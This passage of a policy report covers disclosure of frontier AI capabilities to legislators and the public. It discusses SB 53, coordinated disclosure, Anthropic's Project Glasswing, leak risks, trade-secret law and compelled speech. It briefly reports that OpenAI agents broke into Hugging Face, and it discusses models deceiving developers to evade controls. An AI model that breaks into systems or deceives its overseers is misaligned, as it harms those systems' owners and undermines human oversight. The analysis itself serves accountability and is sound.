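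The internal-use summaries may never reach legislators. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, but it doesn't list these summaries among the documents they may share. The yearly reports won't cover them either, because the emergency office reports on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers' reports. Legislators could ask for a summary, but they would first have to suspect there was something worth asking about.

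A model can also do something alarming without causing a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would count only if their behaviour met that description, which lawyers could probably argue either way.

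#### What the laws mean by catastrophe

The three states wrote these laws to prevent disasters, which limits how much the laws help against a secret advantage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

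If officers in a security office direct a model to hack the army's networks for a president, the model has human oversight, so the attack may fall outside the law's definition even if it causes enormous damage. Advice on how to weaken the courts would fall outside it too. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion wouldn't protect a coup, but officials could claim it applied while their plans were still secret.

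State legislators could require developers to publish a short notice when they start using a substantially more capable model internally. The notice could name the model, give the date and list which of the developer's thresholds the model might cross. Kokotajlo and Ball proposed something similar in 2024. The public would learn less than it does from a system card, but it would learn it while the model was still used only inside the company.

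### What companies volunteer

Companies sometimes tell the public about unreleased models without being legally required to. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

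The public therefore had almost four weeks' notice that the model existed and might be dangerous. Readers could also infer that OpenAI's staff were already using it, since there was internal work to pause. The pause made the warning more believable, because a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to slow down its own work.

But "cannot rule out" is vague. It could mean that Astra had broken into well-defended systems in several tests, or that OpenAI's tests had become too easy to show the limits of Astra's ability. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A hospital would prepare differently for a model that had done this than for one that OpenAI hadn't finished testing. The warning also left out who was using Astra and how much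 computing power they had.

OpenAI gave a different kind of evidence on 6 October, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

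Finished proofs are unusually good evidence. A mathematician can check one without access to the model or trust in OpenAI, though she still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the paper claims. Test scores are harder to verify because outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for how it ran the test.

The manuscripts don't show how often the model failed. Its success rate was about 72% if it tried 1,000 problems, but below 1% if it tried 100,000. The manuscripts also can't show how much computing power each proof took, how much mathematicians helped, or whether the model is equally good at hacking or planning. OpenAI had good reason to choose mathematics, since a new theorem is impressive and frightens few people.

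Publishing a model's work doesn't seem to count as deploying the model under SB 53, because readers get the proofs but not the model. So OpenAI probably didn't have to publish a risk assessment with the manuscripts. If it sent California a summary of the risks of using the model internally, readers of the 722 manuscripts have no right to see it.

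## Security reasons for secrecy

OpenAI could publish 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model partly because theorems are of little use to criminals. Hacking results are harder to publish. The security case for keeping them secret is based on four separate harms, and removing detail prevents only two of them.

### Four harms

The most obvious harm from disclosure is giving people a dangerous method. If a developer published code its model had written to break into hospital record systems, a criminal could run it immediately without using the model. Publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus would be worse, because hospitals can update software faster than anyone can vaccinate a population.

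Disclosure can also expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Even without a working attack, naming the program and the part that contains the flaw may be enough to show skilled attackers where to look.

Rivals can also benefit from learning that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI published test scores for its model o1 but kept the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model of similar ability. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but every competitor could see from OpenAI's scores that the approach worked. Rivals can also learn from silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb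 project.

Finally, news of a capability can speed up a race between states. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state risks falling behind its rivals if it is the only one to slow its AI development. He adds that once other states know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

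Secrecy can speed up a race too. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt it, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, but satellite pictures the next year showed the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles.

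The table shows which harms a developer risks at each level of detail, from a crossed threshold to a working method.

| Level of detail | Hands over a method | Exposes an unrepaired weakness | Shows rivals it is possible | Speeds a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | No | No | Yes, vaguely | Yes |
| Test score | No | No | Yes, and gives them a target to beat | Yes, since scores are easy to compare |
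| Classes of target | No | Slightly, by showing which defences are thin | Yes | Yes |
| Working method | Yes | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw | Yes, and shows them how | Adds little to the news itself |

Redaction therefore works well for details that would directly help an attacker. It does almost nothing to avoid alerting rivals or encouraging a race, because a one-line announcement is enough to alert a foreign government. An official who wants to hide even the fact that a model crossed a threshold must be relying on those two concerns, and they are weak reasons for secrecy when rivals already expect the capability. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking, so anyone following the trend would have expected a model like it within the year.

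### How many people should hold a capability

Davidson and colleagues compare the risk of a coup with proliferation risk, the chance that a dangerous capability reaches terrorists or foreign adversaries. Both risks depend on who can use the capability.

They consider it the worst case for only one person to have a capability, and strongly recommend against it. Nobody else can match that person or test defences against them, so the risk of a coup is very high. If several trusted parties have the capability, each can watch the others, but thieves have a few more places to steal it from. If everyone has it, no small group has an advantage, but terrorists have it too. They think most capabilities could go to everyone with negligible risk, but that weapons research is an exception.

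A developer could block everyone from using the capability, for example by training its model to refuse all requests for weapons designs. But if one person found a way around the refusals, only that person could use it. Davidson and colleagues therefore accept this option only if nobody can get around the guardrails, and a company's own executives are among the people best placed to try.

Having a few holders of a dangerous capability could be much better than having one. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the capability from any given holder. With five holders, the chance of at least one theft each year rises to about 4.9%, but a plotter among the five would have to win over or defeat the other four. This protection works only if the five are independent, so five officials whom the same president can dismiss are not much safer than one.

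How many people should have access also depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues wouldn't share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee their development and use. AI research capabilities should go to employees on several teams and to auditors, and no small group of executives should have much better models or more computing power than everyone else. If developers don't share a capability with trusted outsiders, those outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use and read the logs.

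#### Information without access

Proliferation risk grows much more slowly with the number of people who know about a capability than with the number who can use it. If a hundred legislators learn that a model can take over small company networks, that knowledge does not enable them, or a spy who steals their notes, to take over a network. A working method is an exception, because someone who has the attack code can use it.

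Information also protects people less than access to the AI systems does. An officer who knows about forged orders still has no hacking system of his own. However, a government can inform hundreds of people, whereas it might reasonably limit access to a dozen.

A developer that tests a model learns the result, so capability information cannot be kept from everyone. If the developer tells no one else, only one group has the information, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most.

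### Defenders first, the public later

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose an order in which people should hear about a dangerous capability. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed loosely from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once a fix exists. Their process has five steps:

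1. A finder notices the capability. This could be the developer, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, an office that collects such reports and judges how serious they are.
3. The coordinator passes the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for that type of threat, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order.
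4. The defenders check the finding and prepare for it.
5. The public learns about it later.

In one hypothetical example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the company tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find flaws so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

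The plan works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or lack a system that has it. So secrecy isn't strictly necessary if the developer can keep its weights safe and rivals are far behind. It is a second line of defence and provides extra time.

#### Where the legislature comes in

O'Brien and colleagues ask Congress to create and fund the coordinator, at about $8 million a year for perhaps 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They don't list a congressional committee among the defenders. They want the coordinator to be impartial, but all four of the homes they discuss for it are in executive departments (two in Commerce, one in Homeland Security and one in Energy). A president who wanted to keep a capability to himself could pressure whoever ran the office. However, they describe their process as a minimum that doesn't rule out other channels, so Congress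 could require the coordinator to notify a committee whenever it notifies the defenders.

The comparison with software also fails at the last step. A researcher who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one, then publishes whether or not the company has done so. This gives companies a reason not to stall. With a model in internal deployment, the finders are usually the developer's own staff or evaluators bound by confidentiality, so nobody outside can make the same threat.

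A software maker fixes a flaw on a particular day, and publishing the flaw after that does little damage, but nobody can say when the world has finished preparing for a model that is good at finding flaws in general. Unless the rules set a date for publishing such a model's capabilities, the delay could easily become permanent.

Security law can make people reluctant to report. O'Brien and colleagues note that a tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could commit a crime by receiving them. Companies also worry that recipients with poor security will leak their trade secrets.

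Trump's June 2026 executive order provides for something slightly similar. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that several agencies will set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to help companies, power suppliers and hospitals find and fix software vulnerabilities. A hospital could learn from it which program to update, but it isn't a channel for reporting what new models can do.

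### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic followed a process close to coordinated disclosure when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but it acted as its own coordinator. It said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use it to repair their software.

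Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the public a good deal of information. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine.

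For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic publishes the description after a fix, anyone can confirm that the company had that exact text in April. A company can use this method to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed and later prove that it already knew about it.

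| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic's staff and, for several weeks, many of the partners |
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers |
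| 9 June | The public, in a version with safeguards called Claude Fable 5, until the export controls of 12 June |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access, which also cover newer models |

The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) adds that the US government was among the organisations with early access. Congress got details later. House committee staff received their classified briefing 16 days after the public announcement, when some companies had already been using the model for well over a month.

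Glasswing shows that a developer can tell the public about a capability months before it releases the details or the model. The public learned what kinds of software were vulnerable, and as far as Anthropic has said, the flaws it described were already fixed. The announcement showed competitors what was possible, but OpenAI had a model close to the earlier version of Mythos Preview fairly soon afterwards, which suggests OpenAI's work was already well advanced.

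The programme also ran into a problem that could prolong secrecy. Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and fixing them now took longer than finding them. The list of unrepaired flaws will keep growing as long as this continues. Anyone who holds the list could do a lot of damage with it, so the programme can create the kind of dangerous advantage it was meant to prevent.

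#### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic decided which organisations could protect themselves first. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government and others before the June expansion, but the company set the entry requirements. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* notes that utilities and healthcare had been poorly represented until then, so they waited eight weeks longer than Apple. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a sensible criterion for preventing accidents and crime. Guarding against coups would also require early protection for bodies that serve fewer people directly, such as a parliament's email system or an election office, but none of the 11 launch partners was of that kind.

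Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects the US government to prefer restricted access too, and not only for safety. If the NSA is keeping unpublished flaws for its own spying, it would want to know which of them a new model can find, so it could use them before everyone installs the fix. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret, and the NSA runs its secretariat. Leicht offers no evidence that officials have used Mythos Preview this way, but his argument counts against telling only the executive branch first, because the agency that hears about a flaw may have a reason to leave it open.

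When someone asked Fable 5, the public version, about a risky topic, Anthropic's system switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and normally told the user. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says the system at first gave no notice if it suspected distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised. A silent switch is unfair to customers and can mislead outside testers, who might publish Opus 4.8's results as Fable 5's.

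*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter written after the export controls, blames both the government and Anthropic, which had each shown within two weeks that they could cut people off from a frontier model. It accepts limits on hacking and biological weapons but criticises Anthropic for also restricting the use of Fable 5 to build competing models. The letter is mainly about access to models. The danger of being cut off from information is smaller, since Anthropic can't take back what it published in April.

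### Would legislators leak?

Officials who don't want to brief a legislature often say that legislators leak. There is no good count of leaks, because most leakers hide their identities, but individual cases show what leaks from each branch have looked like.

Legislators have revealed secrets. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too near the surface. He had learned this on a tour of the Pacific. The American admiral in charge of the submarines later blamed him for the loss of ten of them and 800 men, though it's unclear whether the Japanese navy ever noticed the remark. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said on television that American scientists were working on a far more powerful "superbomb",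 though the government had been debating the hydrogen bomb in secret.

The worst known leaks to hostile governments came from the executive side. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow for years, and the Soviet Union executed several of the agents they exposed. Klaus Fuchs had also told the Soviets about early hydrogen-bomb research before Johnson went on television. The comparison isn't fair per person, since around four million Americans hold security clearances and Congress has 535 members, but these cases show that secrets kept inside the executive can still leak.

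Officials also have reasons to exaggerate the danger of leaks. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide who had helped hide the Iran arms sales from Congress, testified that legislators had leaked details of an American operation to intercept a plane carrying hijackers. *Newsweek* then revealed that North himself had been its source.

Hackers are also a risk for both Congress and the executive branch. The Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, confirmed in November 2025 that intruders had broken into its network. In 2015 the federal government's personnel office disclosed the theft of records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

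Telling a legislative committee adds more to the risk of a leak when fewer people already know. Suppose that 500 people at a company and in the executive branch know about a capability, and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Telling 20 legislators and staff who are each ten times as likely to leak raises it to about 50%. If only 20 people knew to begin with, telling the same legislators and staff would raise the chance from 2% to about 20%. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. The objection to telling legislators is strongest when very few people know, which is also when a secret advantage is most dangerous.

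The consequences of a disclosure depend on what the legislators know. May revealed a specific weakness that the enemy could correct. Johnson revealed that a weapon might be possible, and his remark helped start a public debate before President Truman announced in January 1950 that he had decided to go ahead. When Senator Warner told an open hearing in June 2026 what he had heard about Mythos and classified systems, he didn't identify any flaws. A committee that knows the classes of target but not the methods can leak little that would help an attacker.

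A leak to a newspaper also warns the potential victims, along with everyone else, while a foreign intelligence service that buys a secret keeps it to itself. If the secret is that a president's office has a hacking system, publication may stop the president from using it.

### Compromises, and who controls them

Most compromises either limit the detail each recipient gets or delay publication. The full and redacted versions that Davidson and colleagues want are a simple way to limit detail by recipient. A scheme with more levels of access could be based on the four harms. The developer would immediately announce that a model had crossed a threshold, tell a committee and an auditor which classes of target the model could attack, and give working methods only to the people who could fix the flaws. The developer would publish the methods once most users had installed the fix.

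Delaying disclosure suits a weakness that someone is repairing, because the reason for secrecy ends when the repair is done. When the danger is helping rivals, the reason weakens as they catch up. Ball's 2025 estimate that a given capability costs about a tenth as much a year later implies that one costing $10 million now would cost about $100,000 in two years. By then, a government that still kept the model's test scores secret would mainly be withholding them from its own voters.

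A declassification date sets in advance when information will stop being secret. American agencies must automatically declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, subject to exemptions. That is far too long for AI, where a limit of 12 or 18 months would make more sense.

All of these compromises are flawed because the holder of the secret usually administers them. A developer or an agency decides which tier a fact belongs to, whether a flaw counts as repaired, and whether to extend the deadline. In 1992 Congress required the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that releasing a record would do too much harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both let agencies withhold some records, and the government released many of the remaining documents only in March 2025.

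A better provision of the same law created a temporary board of five citizens from outside government who could order agencies to release records. Only the president could overrule them. The board reviewed tens of thousands of documents before it closed in 1998. A similar board for AI could make information public on its scheduled date unless the board agreed to an extension, so that the developer or agency would have to argue for secrecy. The board would still be vulnerable if a president could dismiss its members, as he now can at most agencies. Congress could reduce this risk by having party leaders from both chambers choose some of the members, or by giving the job to a congressional office.

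A board can't order the release of a report it doesn't know exists. A law could address this with the technique from Project Glasswing, by requiring developers to publish a hash of every full capability report on the day they finish it and to leave a sealed copy with the legislature. The hash would reveal nothing about the model, but legislators would know that the report existed and could ask to see it, and nobody could change it undetected before the release date.

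## Commercial reasons for secrecy

Competitors can't learn anything from a hash, so a company gives up almost nothing by publishing one. A readable report might help a rival even if it wouldn't help an attacker, and American law protects some business information solely because disclosing it could help competitors.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also be worth money because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Most states use much the same test. Buying a product and working out how it functions is a proper means, so a company can't claim as a secret anything a customer could easily discover that way.

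AI developers rely heavily on trade secrets because patents suit them badly. A patent holder gets about 20 years of exclusive rights but has to publish the invention. A developer could also hardly tell whether a rival was using its patented training method inside a private data centre.

The table applies the federal test to things a developer might report.

| Information | Trade secret? | Reason |
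|---|---|---|
| Training methods, code and weights | Yes | They would save rivals months of work, and customers can't see them |
| What a released model can do | Usually not | Any customer can test it |
| What an unreleased model can do | Arguable, until release | Outsiders can't test it, but a score doesn't tell a rival how to match it |
| Launch plans | Often, until the announcement | Rivals could time their own launches to compete |
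| Who uses a model inside the company, and with how much compute | Often | Rivals could work out the company's research priorities and costs |

Courts have sometimes given business plans strong protection. In 1995 a federal appeals court temporarily kept William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, from taking a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade, because he knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the year. A developer could argue that a rival would likewise change its plans if it learned an unreleased model's scores. That argument no longer applies once the model goes on sale. It is also weak for an ability the company will never sell, such as forging military orders, because keeping that ability secret wins no customers.

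### What developers stand to lose

Information can be commercially valuable without being a trade secret, and a developer's lead over its competitors is short. Suppose a model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it. If competitors change their research because of a report on the model and catch up a month sooner, the company loses $1 billion, far more than any evaluator costs. Copiers could also use a list of the model's best skills to decide which of its answers to collect for training their own models.

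Keeping a secret is much safer than suing after it leaks, because companies can't count on the courts to repair the damage. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge permanently dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

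Companies also worry about how investors will react. News that a model has crossed a danger threshold might lead them to expect delays, lawsuits or new regulation, and make the company's shares harder to sell. Lawyers for unhappy shareholders would also compare what executives told a legislative committee with what they told investors, so a cautious company lawyer would advise telling both as little as possible.

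Writing the reports costs relatively little. Twenty staff at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the billion-dollar training run that Davidson and colleagues expect by 2027. The expense would be a heavier burden for smaller companies, especially if every state required a different form. Waiting for officials to read a report before launch could harm a company much more, because a 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead.

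Commercial interests are a good reason to keep methods secret and not to make companies wait. They are a weaker reason to withhold what a model can do, and Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024 to separate that information from the method. If every developer has to report, each loses some secrecy but learns about its rivals, so the industry loses little unless foreign developers read the reports without filing any. Bommasani and colleagues expect more transparency to help competition, which is good for customers, though the leading company may not welcome it.

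The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for a model that does AI research in-house, because a secret lead is worth most there. Davidson and colleagues worry about such a model for the same reason. A company can reasonably ask to keep information about the model from its competitors, but that is not a reason to keep it from a committee that can hold it in confidence.

### How regulators keep business secrets

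American regulators already handle valuable secrets. Drug companies describe their manufacturing processes to the Food and Drug Administration, which doesn't publish them. Federal officials who reveal trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

Journalists can still request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) greatly broadened this exemption. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store earned from food stamps. Many courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement by six votes to three and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually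 keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

A developer that sends test results to an agency under such an assurance can therefore be fairly sure that a newspaper won't get them, even if publication wouldn't harm the developer. This makes companies more willing to report, but their reports to an agency do little to inform the public.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so nobody could use it to obtain a developer's report from a committee. But a member of Congress could reveal what the report says, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put most of the rest on its record. A company whose secrets came out that way couldn't sue the member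 and would have to rely on the chamber for discipline. The company would have less to fear if its report described what the model can do but not how it was built.

#### When the government breaks its promise

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) limits what the government can do with secrets it holds. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on studies that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay for taking them.

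Monsanto's claim over each study depended on the law in force when it submitted the study. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of data that companies marked as secret, so publishing those studies could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew that the agency might publish their data and submitted it anyway to sell their products, so Monsanto had no claim over studies from that period. For the 1972 to 1978 studies, it could seek compensation but couldn't stop publication.

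If lawmakers want AI reports to become public after 12 or 18 months, they should put the date in the law before the first report arrives. California didn't do this for the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send under SB 53. If it later decided to publish summaries it had already received, it might have to compensate developers for any trade secrets in them.

A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to explain large price rises to a state department, which publishes what they report. The department withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that using this exception would always be a taking, but lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal courts in California and other western states, where most frontier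 developers have their headquarters. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with part of the decision, accepted that Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained such an exception, so companies couldn't reasonably expect absolute protection.

PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling would prevent a manufacturer from ever claiming compensation. Oregon (2026) replied that the judges had only refused to strike down the law in advance, over disclosures that might never happen, and that a company could still sue if the state published a particular secret.

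### Redaction under SB 53

SB 53 lets a frontier developer black out parts of the documents it has to publish. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, a redaction must be necessary for at least one of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting US national security
- complying with federal or state law

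Embarrassment and lost sales aren't on the list. A developer can't lawfully remove a poor safety result just because customers would dislike it.

The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A developer might label a missing half page "trade secret", or it might write "score on an internal test of AI research, withheld because competitors could infer our release date". The longer note reveals very little and gives readers a specific claim to dispute. The law doesn't clearly require that much detail, and a developer could claim that even describing the missing passage would reveal the secret.

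SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, which gives the attorney general time to demand it in an enforcement case. However, developers don't have to send the full text to anyone, and the law doesn't appoint anybody to check it, so an auditor would see it only if the developer agreed.

Oregon's experience suggests that companies claim secrecy often when it is easy to do so. By May 2020 drug makers had filed 1,112 reports containing 4,865 trade-secret claims, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total above 10,500 by the end of 2023. According to the Ninth Circuit, the state had never published any of the information claimed as a trade secret. Many of the claims may have been valid, but companies risked nothing by claiming too much. California officials have even less room to override secrecy claims, because SB 53's redaction clause has no public-interest exception.

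Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing an incident report to the Legislature, and they must leave anything that would compromise those secrets out of the yearly summary. A legislature that wanted full reports would have to require them by law.

### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. American courts are strictest when a law makes someone express a political or ideological opinion. Such a law must serve a compelling purpose in the least restrictive way. Judges are more lenient about laws on commercial speech, such as advertising and product information, which need only a substantial purpose and a reasonably close fit between the law and that purpose. They often apply an even looser test when a law requires disclosure of plain, uncontroversial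 facts.

#### X Corp. v. Bonta

In 2022 California required large social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other categories, and what they did about them. X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued. In September 2024 an appeals court ruled for X because the reports made companies take positions on controversial subjects in the state's terms. California settled in February 2025 and dropped the disputed reporting requirements.

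Another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, involved a requirement more like a confidential report on AI. California wanted online businesses to tell the state how their services might harm children, and it argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to reports made to the government. The court disagreed and applied the strictest First Amendment test, because companies would have had to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could therefore bring a free-speech challenge even if only a committee would read its report.

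#### xAI and the training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems, covering twelve listed topics. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest on its face. xAI argues that the law takes trade secrets without payment, compels speech and is too vague.

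A federal judge refused to block California's AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI hadn't identified its own specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. He treated the summaries that the law requires as commercial speech. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs, and Mondaq suggests that this leaves xAI to explain why its situation is different. xAI has a better argument about timing, because AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before California passed it, and under *Monsanto* what a company could expect at the time matters.

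xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

#### A confidential report to a legislature

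Those two decisions suggest that the wording of a reporting duty matters more than its recipient. The drug-price law survived because it required economic information about particular products, not political opinions. Judge Bea would have struck down the duty to explain a price rise, but accepted the duties to report prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market.

The climate ruling came on 9 November 2026. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges blocked the duties to estimate supply-chain emissions and to report financial risks from climate change because they thought these probably violated the First Amendment.

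A test result such as "3 of 10 attempts" resembles a figure for a company's own emissions, because the developer measured it on its own system. An estimate of the risk of a coup looks more like the reports that the judges blocked, and it is closer to a political opinion than anything else Davidson and colleagues want shared. SB 53's risk assessments fall somewhere in between, though the law lets developers set their own thresholds, whereas X had to use the state's categories.

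The drug ruling treated the reports as commercial speech partly because people could buy the drugs. Nobody can buy an unreleased model that a company uses internally. If a court decided that a report on such a model wasn't commercial speech, it might apply the strictest test. But the Ninth Circuit doubted that tests designed for advertising suit reports to the government at all. It preferred to reserve the strictest test for requirements to make political or ideological statements, though it didn't have to settle the point. In 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already taken a lenient view when an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

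A duty to give a committee test results, version names, dates and amounts of compute would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. It might survive even the strictest legal test, since preventing an illegal seizure of power is a compelling purpose and a confidential report is less intrusive than a published one. Legislators could ask companies to add their own risk estimates voluntarily.

### Selling models and selling shares

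Developers also have strong reasons to publicize what their models can do. They publish test scores at almost every launch, and OpenAI has advertised mathematics done by a model that nobody outside the company could use. A company that has advertised an ability can hardly claim it is a trade secret. Some firms also exaggerate. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI.

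Companies that sell shares to the public must give buyers a prospectus describing the business and its main risks, and may have to compensate them if it misstates or misleadingly omits a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Private sales involve far less paperwork, but fraud law still forbids half-truths. A developer would take a serious legal risk if it told investors that its best model was safe to sell when its own tests had shown that the model could break into banks' computer systems.

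When a listed company files an important contract with the SEC, it may black out terms it keeps private only if they aren't material. SB 53 lets a developer remove a trade secret however important it is, so it doesn't guarantee the public the access to important information that investors have.

Shareholders are unlikely to hear about a secret AI capability. A hacking system that one office uses could be too small to be material to a company with as much revenue as Alphabet, Google's parent. A 1977 statute also lets an agency head, with the president's authority, excuse a company from its duty to keep accurate books on national-security work by directing it in writing to cooperate. The agency must send a summary of these directives to the House and Senate intelligence committees every October.
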